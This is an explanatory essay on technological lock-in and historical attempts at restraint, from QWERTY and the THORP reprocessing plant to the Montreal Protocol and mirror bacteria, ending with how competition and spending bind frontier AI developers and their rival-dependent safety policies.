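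Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments behind claims of Dvorak's superiority were dubious. They cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent, and argued that retraining typists would never pay for itself. Douglas Puffert, the economic historian who wrote *Path Dependence*, accepts their conclusion about retraining, but cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. Puffert also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on other keyboards, but did not show that any did so when it mattered.

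Puffert replies more generally that early adopters in such cases usually can't foresee how the alternatives will turn out. Many early railway builders expected to serve only local traffic and had no idea that gauge would matter so much later. A gauge also has no owner who could profit from subsidising it.

If retraining costs more than faster typing is worth, typists would be right to stay with QWERTY even if they could all switch together. QWERTY would then be a poor example of a trap that everyone would gain by leaving together. It would still show how past investment makes a technology hard to leave, because people who have already learned QWERTY must retrain to switch.

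Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which engineers adapted from submarines. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to this early adoption and the heavy development that followed, and reports that other designs are considered better. But nobody has built and improved those designs on nearly the same scale, so we can't be sure how good they would have become. The coal wagons are stronger evidence of an inferior technology surviving, because railways abroad already used larger ones. Puffert notes, however, that nobody has worked out whether the savings from larger wagons would have justified the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons.

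### Collingridge's dilemma

The order in which Arthur's seven adopters arrived also determined how much intervention would have cost. After the fourth, A led by two. A payment of just over 4 would have persuaded the fifth to take B and kept both technologies in contention. After the seventh, a government that wanted S-types to choose B again would have had to pay the next three people a total of between 6 and 18, depending on their types. If it had waited until twenty people had chosen, it would have had to pay the next sixteen a total of between 136 and 200.

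But when the fifth adopter arrived, nobody could have known which technology would turn out better, or that the market was about to tip. David Collingridge described this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily control a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, other technologies and habits have adjusted to it, and control has become slow and expensive.

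Collingridge, who didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem, advised choosing technologies whose faults would show up quickly and be cheap to correct, and keeping other options open. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) suggests that a government could buy whichever technology seems to be losing while the market is still young. Some airlines similarly buy from both Airbus and Boeing so that neither becomes a monopoly. Keeping a second option available costs money every year, and the buyer may never need it.

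### Entrapment at THORP

People sometimes learn of a problem with a technology before it is too late to act. The main reason for building the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, had disappeared before the plant opened. THORP separated plutonium from used nuclear fuel. Its state-owned builder, British Nuclear Fuels Ltd (BNFL), expected future "fast breeder" reactors to need the plutonium, and foreign customers to pay well for the service.

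*Endless Trouble* (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, 2019) traces how the commitment grew. Parliament approved the plant in May 1978 by 224 votes to 80. The Liberal leader, David Steel, warned that it would be hard to draw back later. The energy secretary, Tony Benn, promised many opportunities to review progress, but Parliament did not return to the matter for fifteen years. Meanwhile BNFL signed contracts with electricity companies in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, which paid for most of the £2.8 billion plant. Governments scaled back or abandoned their breeder programmes, and in 1990 Britain announced the end of its own.

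Officials met in 1992 and 1993 to decide whether the finished plant should open. Tom Burke, a ministerial adviser who had run the British branch of Friends of the Earth, proposed scrapping it. BNFL would instead charge its customers for storing their fuel, and could supply any plutonium they needed from Britain's existing stock. No radioactive fuel had yet been through the plant, so scrapping it then would also have avoided the cost of dismantling a contaminated one, which the authorities now estimate at £3.7 billion.

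The officials feared that foreign customers would claim breach of contract and demand their share of the construction money back. BNFL had already spent that money but might have had to repay it if it stopped, so the sunk cost became a financial reason to continue. Officials also worried about Britain's commercial reputation while it was trying to attract Japanese investment. One official told William Walker, who wrote the report's political history, that "it's sometimes right to do the wrong thing".

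According to Walker, the Japanese and German electricity companies wanted to get out too. The Japanese companies felt they had to defend reprocessing because they needed somewhere to send their used fuel. German law required reprocessing until 1994, and changed only after Britain had authorised the plant. If this is right, all sides might have gained from ending the contracts together. This claim is plausible but not established, because the agreements between governments were confidential, nobody has published a full balance sheet, and Forwood had campaigned against the plant for years.

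One BNFL customer, Scottish Nuclear, tried to leave on its own. In 1992 it applied to store its used fuel on site, which it estimated would save £45 million a year. BNFL and the government feared that other customers would follow, so they put heavy pressure on the company, and it dropped the plan after BNFL offered it better terms. Leaving would have saved Scottish Nuclear money and might have led others to leave too, so those who stood to lose had good reason to pay it to stay.

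THORP opened in 1994 and closed in 2018. It took about nineteen years to process the 7,000 tonnes that BNFL had planned to process in the first ten. By the time it closed, it had no new customers, and running it longer would have required billions of pounds of new investment, so its owner was in the same position as the power company whose plant has worn out.

Walker's *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000) advises people making such commitments to preserve a way out, and to "think about extrication as well as engagement" before signing. It doesn't conclude that they should avoid the commitments. Nobody would have financed a plant like THORP without contracts and political support.

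### Breaking out of lock-in

A power company can change technologies once its contracts expire and its equipment wears out, but a railway can't change its gauge just by waiting, because its track has to match the lines it connects to. When users depend on one another in this way, somebody has to weaken the dependence or give them a reason to switch together.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff used Arthur's model to study what would release a market. An S-type chooses A once

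A's lead > strength of preference for B ÷ value added by each earlier adopter

In the seven-person example, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 1 = 2. Reducing the value that each earlier adopter adds makes lock-in harder to sustain, but in a large market the reduction has to be enormous to break it. If A leads by 5,000, an S-type will return to B only if each earlier adopter adds less than 0.0004. This helps explain why even very large changes in the strength of this effect usually failed to break a lock-in in the reported simulations. When a change was big enough, the market tended to lock in to the other technology. In another simulation, S-types ignored the number of earlier adopters whenever A had more than two-thirds of the market, and the two technologies always returned to sharing it.

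Compatibility can also make a trend easier to leave. If a dominant software company has to let rival programs work with its system, customers lose less by choosing a rival. The company would usually resist, so enforcing compatibility may require a regulator with power over the company.

A new technology can also grow in a market that the old one doesn't control. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff give the example of the DVD, which could store computer data as well as films. VHS cassettes remained dominant for some time after the DVD appeared, but the DVD could grow without VHS customers, who switched quickly once it was common enough.

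A trend can become easier to leave when the established technology stops working. Farmers can control pests with chemicals or with insects that eat the pests, but chemicals drifting from neighbouring fields kill the helpful insects. A farmer who is the only one to stop spraying may therefore benefit little, and persuading everyone nearby to stop can be difficult. *Path Dependence* reports that new pests, or resistance to the chemicals, have sometimes disrupted farmers' reliance on spraying. Resistance lowers the value of spraying for all the farmers at about the same time.

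Large systems can also decline. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) extends the study of such systems to what happens after they mature. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* applies the idea to the American nuclear weapons complex after the Cold War, and describes how a system could break down as it loses materials, institutions and the practical knowledge people gain on the job. Because a system needs constant renewal, it can lose momentum if organisations stop hiring and training. But the same losses make it hard to restart. An actor that expects its rivals to continue may keep its laboratories and factories going mainly because it could not rebuild them in time to catch up.

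## How have such trends been stopped or turned in the past?

Attempts to stop or turn a technological trend have had very mixed results. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments although nobody could force them to. The Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons and then greatly enlarged its programme for making them. The outcome seems to depend largely on how strongly expectations, rivals and past investment pushed each actor to continue, and on whether others could see what it was doing.

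### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment that autumn. By the summer of 1973, a new enzyme had made it possible to splice almost any two pieces of DNA (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*), so one scientist's restraint had little effect.

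On 17 April 1974 Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That July they released a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everybody observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, then made such rules a condition of its grants.

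Many scientists wanted to continue the experiments, and they competed hard. In 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, confronted a young NIH virologist who had not shared samples of some hybrid viruses, and listed ways of forcing him to hand them over. But the seven-month moratorium covered every laboratory, so none fell behind its rivals, and each could do other experiments in the meantime. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that Berg's group kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. Nobody had yet built factories that depended on the deferred work. Scientists would also have gained little by breaking the moratorium in secret, since they get credit for discoveries by publishing them.

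Past investment was therefore weak, and a common pause could suspend the kind of competition that existed. Both soon changed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to develop them, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Berg believes that people later lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products. Companies nevertheless followed the safety rules, which did not bind them, and Grace finds that they did so more rigorously than most universities. Commercial interest seems to have reduced support for a ban but not the use of precautions.

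The moratorium slowed some experiments and changed how scientists did them, but it was never meant to end the research. The authorities relaxed the rules over the years as the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Nobody knows whether the same scientists would have given up the technology for good if the evidence had shown serious dangers.

### America leaves the supersonic race

It is harder for a government to leave a technological race while its rivals carry on, but the United States did so in 1971, when it gave up building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde, which would fly at twice the speed of sound. In June 1963, Pan American, the leading American international airline, took options on six Concordes, and the next day President Kennedy announced an American programme. People in the industry widely assumed that supersonic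 airliners were next. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs, and at the end of 1966 it chose Boeing to build the aircraft.

The Nixon administration, Boeing, the engine maker General Electric and the aerospace unions all wanted to continue the supersonic aircraft programme. They warned that the country would lose jobs and exports to Europe. Opponents doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself and objected to the sonic boom, the thunderclap that people on the ground hear when a supersonic aircraft passes over. In 1964 the government had tested whether the public would tolerate the noise by producing more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. On 24 March 1971, a few days after a similar vote in the House of Representatives, the Senate refused further funds by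 51 votes to 46, although the government had already spent roughly a billion dollars. When the House tried to revive the programme in May, the manufacturers said that restarting would cost at least another half a billion dollars, and the Senate refused again.

Britain's new Labour government also tried to get out of Concorde in 1964, but the treaty had no withdrawal clause, and the government's lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages. Each partner thus kept the other in the project, much as BNFL and its foreign customers did at THORP. The cost, estimated at £150 million to £170 million in 1962, grew to more than £1 billion.

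Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with their supersonic airliners after the American withdrawal, but their customers stopped them. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and the price of fuel rose steeply at the end of that year. Only fourteen Concordes served with airlines, between 1976 and 2003. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, which had first flown in December 1968, two months before Concorde, carried passengers on 55 flights before the airline Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978.

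The United States could not stop supersonic flight by declining to build the aircraft, because others could build them without it. It had more control as a regulator. In 1973 it banned civil supersonic flights over its territory, which closed the world's largest aviation market to the aircraft except along the coasts. Concorde might have failed without the ban, though, because it burned so much fuel per passenger. Manufacturers kept competing, but on size, range and cost per seat, and Boeing did very well from the slower 747. Abandoning supersonic airliners turned out not to be ruinous because they were not worth building, which Congress suspected but could not have known. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the overland ban, so the future of civil supersonic flight over the United States is open again after half a century.

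### Ozone and the trade ban

The chemicals that damage the ozone layer had a large and profitable market when governments began to restrict them. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, did not burn, and were useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could break down the high-altitude ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. World production dipped, then rose to roughly a million tonnes a year as growth in other uses and other countries offset the cuts.

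CFC producers wanted to continue, partly because they were competing with each other. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because they would have cost more, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Part of the problem was that companies couldn't count on future demand for substitutes. Once governments set dates for the end of CFCs, chemical companies could expect that demand and invest to meet it, much as chip suppliers invested to meet the dates in the semiconductor roadmap.

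On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. These chemicals do the same harm wherever they are released, so the OECD describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which no country has enough incentive to act alone. The treaty's trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, gave countries a reason to join. The amended text required members to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty by 1 January 1990. The original version, in UNEP's text, also barred developing countries that had joined from exporting the chemicals to outsiders from 1993, and provided for a ban on products that contained them.

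A change to the ten-firm game shows what such a ban can do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fast firm always got 5 more than it would have got by going slow. Suppose now that slow firms refuse to trade with fast ones, and each refusal costs a fast firm 1. If *m* of its nine rivals are slow, a slow firm still gets 2*m*, but a fast one gets

2*m* + 5 − *m* = *m* + 5

A firm does better by going slow when *m* is above 5. The refusal to trade has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a firm will go slow once six of its rivals do. The firms still need a way to start together. If the agreement binds nobody until seven firms have signed, none of them has to risk going slow alone, and the other three will then want to join. The Montreal Protocol had a similar clause, which kept it from taking effect until at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's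 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. The economist Scott Barrett has explained the protocol's success in much the same way.

The calculation assumes that refusing to trade costs the slow firms nothing, and that every outsider needs the trade. China and India had large home markets and stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries. By 1997, according to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified the protocol. Rich countries stopped making most halons, related chemicals used to fight fires, by 1994 and most CFCs by 1996. Developing countries followed by 2010. Governments made exceptions where there was no acceptable substitute. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* lists asthma inhalers and the fire-suppression systems of submarines and aircraft among them.

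The Montreal Protocol came closer to ending a profitable technology than any other agreement discussed here, but manufacturers often replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons. These do not damage the ozone layer but, as the WTO notes, they strongly warm the climate, and the parties are now phasing them down too. Smugglers also evaded the controls by selling CFCs in rich countries in the 1990s. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although governments declared almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which measure the gas directly and do not rely on producers' records, traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell back.

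### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

Biological weapons can go undetected until somebody uses them or has an accident. The United States nevertheless gave up its own before any treaty required it to. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the stockpile destroyed. The military chiefs wanted to keep a capability, but Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a country with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that by developing them the United States would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Competition was weak for the United States because it did not need to match an enemy's biological weapons when it could threaten to retaliate in another way.

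The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its official custodians. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

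At about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began to expand its biological weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded its leaders that the new genetics could produce better weapons. From around 1973 the government built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000. Some of its scientists worked on making bacteria resistant to antibiotics, a kind of work that Paul Berg's group had asked the world's biologists to defer. The moratorium's record of universal observance therefore covers only scientists whose work others could see, because nobody outside could have checked the secret laboratories.

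In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but after visiting the city in the early 1990s, he and his colleagues established that the anthrax had come through the air from the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, so nobody can be sure that the whole programme ended.

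Slow detection makes cheating more attractive, and the repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma shows by how much. There a cheat got 23 instead of 18, but only for one round. If the others take *T* rounds to notice, it gets 23 in each of them, and honesty pays only when

*δ*^*T* ≥ 5/18

where *δ* is again the value a firm puts on each round relative to the one before. If a round is a year and the others take fifteen years, about as long as Biopreparat stayed hidden, *δ* has to be nearly 92 per cent, up from 28. Even a fairly patient government might then cheat, and the calculation still assumes that the others will punish it once they know.

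Alibek says that until he toured American sites in December 1991, he believed the United States had a secret programme of its own. If Soviet leaders believed the same, the two countries might have been in a coordination game, and inspections could have reassured both. If the leaders only wanted an advantage, reassurance would have encouraged them to continue. Historians can't tell which is true because they have had little access to the relevant archives. In either case, the treaty failed to restrain the country that saw something to gain, although it satisfied the one with the least to lose by stopping.

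### Mirror bacteria

The newest attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life, including DNA and the building blocks of proteins, could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that somebody could build one within ten to thirty years and that it could be extraordinarily dangerous. Two of them write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

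All three mechanisms are still weak in the case of mirror bacteria. No company sells them, and no country is known to be racing to build them. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) includes longer-lasting medicines and long-term data storage among the hoped-for benefits, but individual mirror molecules could provide at least some of the medicines without a living organism. The 38 scientists published a forecast hoping to keep it from coming true, and it has already led some researchers to give up work they might have done.

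The steps towards a mirror cell are more attractive than the cell itself. Drug researchers want mirror proteins because the body breaks them down slowly, and other biologists want to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts. WHO (2026) names mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible key precursors. Researchers with good reasons for their work could therefore make the last step to a mirror bacterium easier, even if none of them intended to build one.

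Governments have taken some limited action on this. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms", a phrase that appears in a footnote to its policy on dangerous research with germs. A ban on privately funded work would need new legislation, but the policy requires institutions that take federal money for such research to report any they do with other funds. It gave agencies until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. By September 2026 no government had passed a law against the research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy.

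Other bodies have relied on advice. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar issued a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Britain's main public funder of research only added the subject to its guidance on misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that scientists and funders begin with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments not to create mirror bacteria.

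Scientists disagree about how much research toward mirror life to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that creating a mirror organism "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. One can accept this and still oppose creating a mirror organism, so the dispute is mainly over which precursors to restrict. Methods for detecting mirror organisms are not much help yet. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a proposal to detect them by how they twist light from fluorescent dyes, but its inventors have not tested it.

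As of late 2026 nobody had created mirror life, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years. We would therefore expect none to exist yet, with or without the warning. The effort to prevent it will be tested only when a laboratory could complete the organism and has some reason to do so.

### What made the difference

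| Case | Who had to stop | Could others see a breach? | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | One small research field | Yes, if the work was published | Other experiments | Pause, then work under rules |
| Supersonic airliners | Three national or joint programmes | Yes | Larger, slower jets | Market failed after one builder left |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A few large producers, nearly all countries | Mostly | New chemicals, once regulation was expected | Nearly complete phase-out |
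| Biological weapons | Any state with the skill to make them | Hardly | Nuclear weapons, for some states | One power stopped, another expanded |
| Mirror bacteria | A small number of laboratories | Uncertain | Separate mirror molecules | Undecided |

Early restraint required little sacrifice from the molecular biologists, and it has required little so far with mirror bacteria. Collingridge's dilemma applies to both cases because people had to act before they knew whether the danger was real, and fears about recombinant DNA mostly proved unfounded. The ozone case shows that a late reversal can also work, even against an established industry with customers worldwide. But the delay did lasting harm because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

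The number of actors seems to matter less than one might expect. The Montreal Protocol succeeded even though it needed nearly every country to take part, while the Biological Weapons Convention failed largely because of one country. It helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could limit production through those companies. Any competent state could keep developing biological weapons on its own, and the weapons may even have become more valuable to it once other states gave them up.

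The successes differ more clearly from the worst failure in how easily violations could be seen. Atmospheric scientists could detect illegal CFCs from another country, and a molecular biologist could not win credit for a secret experiment, but the Soviet government hid factories. Visibility probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Soviet Union also had stronger reasons to cheat than a refrigerator manufacturer did. Still, an agreement on AI would face a similar difficulty to the extent that developers could conceal their work.

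A substitute makes a technology easier to give up only if the actor considers it adequate. Nixon saw nuclear weapons as an adequate substitute for biological weapons, but Soviet planners, who also had nuclear weapons, still wanted biological ones. Substitutes for CFCs barely existed when governments began to negotiate, and the prospect of regulation helped to create them. The lack of a substitute at the start of a negotiation is therefore weaker evidence that restraint will fail than it may seem.

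### Selected cases and unprofitable technologies

People who write about technological restraint tend to choose cases by their outcomes. The research group AI Impacts, which collects examples of "resisted technological temptations", finds them by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. Suppose people have tried to restrain technologies a hundred times and succeeded in twenty. If writers remember half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, they will describe ten successes and eight failures, and restraint will seem to work more often than not.

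The bias can also make restraint look rarer than it was. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly looked at every large-scale technology ban he could find from the last thousand years and concluded that it is very hard to say no. But a list of official bans leaves out technologies that people quietly decided not to build, and those decisions leave few records. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that there have been surprisingly many such cases, including some technologies that people at the time thought inevitable. Neither list gives a success rate, because nobody has counted all the attempts. Individual cases also need checking, as the story of Japan's abandoned guns showed.

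The five cases here are famous, so we can't estimate that rate from them either. But we can still learn something about what changes an actor's conduct from some comparisons within them, however the cases became famous. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when it expected no regulation and resumed it when it expected some. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same treaty, but only the United States kept it. A single success is also enough to disprove the claim that nobody ever gives up a useful technology.

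Another objection is that people gave up some of these technologies because they were not worth keeping. This is most true of the supersonic airliner, which lost money for the governments that persisted with it. It is partly true of America's biological weapons, since Nixon's advisers did not think the country needed the weapons he gave up. It is not true of CFCs, which were still selling well when governments banned them. Restraint can also affect what is profitable. The American ban on supersonic flights over land removed routes that might have earned money, and the treaty on CFCs gave their substitutes a market. Still, restraint came most easily where the actors had the least to lose, so these cases may be a poor guide to what will happen when actors have a great deal to lose.

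None of the five cases involved returns as large as those investors and governments expect from AI. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up and still prosper. The largest figure for a technology that people have held back from is for geoengineering, which is not among the five. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. But that is mostly a benefit to the world at large, and a company that cooled the planet would have no obvious way to charge for it, whereas a developer that builds a better AI model can sell it the same day.

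Recombinant DNA comes closest of the five in this respect, because it became the basis of a large industry. Its moratorium came before the industry existed and lasted seven months. By Berg's account, people lost interest in a ban once they could see the products.

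## How far does frontier AI development fit the pattern?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most frontier AI development, which means building the most capable general-purpose AI models. They expect the models to keep improving, have spent heavily on that expectation, and watch one another closely. All three mechanisms are therefore at work, but they don't bind developers equally. Researchers disagree about whether a company or country that slowed down would lose much.

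### Forecasts in the budgets

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. In their data the error was roughly proportional to

(computing power)^−0.05

so ten times the computing power cut it by about 11 per cent. Other researchers have since revised the numbers, but developers still plan around relationships of this kind, which they call scaling laws.

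A scaling law relates the resources developers put into a model to how well it performs. Unlike Moore's law, it has no timetable, so it would hold just as well if the next tenfold increase in resources took thirty years. How fast models improve depends on how fast companies buy computing power and how fast researchers find better methods, and expectations affect both. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the boom as a series of bets that AI will keep improving, that demand will keep growing, and that society will keep finding the chips and electricity.

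Companies have to commit this money early because a large data centre takes a year or more to build, so they base this year's budget on a forecast of what models will be like in two or three years. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion that OpenAI expected to reach by the end of 2025. The commitments made sense only if models kept improving and customers kept buying, and the spending would itself help to improve the models. Neil Lincoln worked in much the same way when he started from an expected gain in speed and then looked for the hardware to reach it.

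AI development resembles supercomputing imperfectly, because AI developers don't seem to share one expected rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. If the industry were holding itself to a fixed target, growth would have been steadier.

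Companies also buy chips to meet current demand, not only because of what they believe about the future. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because heavy use of its new model, Astra, was straining its computing capacity. A company that turns customers away for lack of chips has a good reason to buy more, whatever it thinks about the next decade.

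In principle, we can separate belief from present returns by asking what developers would buy if they were sure models had stopped improving. They would still buy chips to serve their customers, but they would have little reason to pay for bigger training runs or to build far beyond the demand they could foresee. Published accounts rarely divide spending this way, so it's hard to say how large each part is. But the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its commitments suggests that expected returns accounted for most of its plans in 2025. Spending based on expected returns could disappear quickly. Axios lists disappointing revenue among the things that could turn the markets against AI, and if they did turn, the trend might slow sharply without anyone deciding to slow it.

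### Chips, leases and loans

The large technology companies report their capital spending to investors. The figures below include ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Company's forecast for 2026, early that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | $32 billion | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $28 billion | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

Some companies have also borrowed. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. That month it also arranged for a joint venture, owned mostly by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl, to build a data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Meta will rent the site, at first for only four years. If Meta leaves during the first sixteen years and the site has lost value, it may have to compensate the venture, up to a limit. Meta has thus kept the option to leave, as William Walker advised after studying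 THORP, but leaving could be expensive.

These sums probably bind developers to the trend less than their size suggests. The same AI chips can often train a new model or run an existing one, so a developer that stopped training while customers were waiting for capacity could immediately use much of its hardware to serve them. Its losses would come later, from competition, as customers left for rivals' better models. Chips also need replacing soon. Companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so developers have to decide whether to continue far more often than a railway has to decide whether to keep its gauge.

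The exception is a company that can meet its debts and contracts only if it grows. Alphabet can pay for much of its construction from the profits of an established business, but a developer that has promised to spend nine times its revenue would have to grow or renegotiate even if it had no competitors.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies show how much they worry about competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

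Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends measures for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

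Anthropic still promises, in two situations, to delay models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, which is when the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model took the greatest risks. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads this as permission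 to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would suit a firm in a coordination game but not one in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic seems to think, or at least hope, that it is in a coordination game, but it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors are being careful.

OpenAI had earlier adopted a clause that depends on rivals' conduct. It announced in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025)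 reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still using it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of ability in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its use of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted comparable ones.

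The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one developer has released a dangerous system, a second developer, and then a third, can truthfully say that its own release adds less risk than it would have before.

These clauses are good evidence that developers believe they would lose customers or influence if they held back, but weaker evidence that they actually would, because a company that wanted to go fast anyway would also want such a clause.

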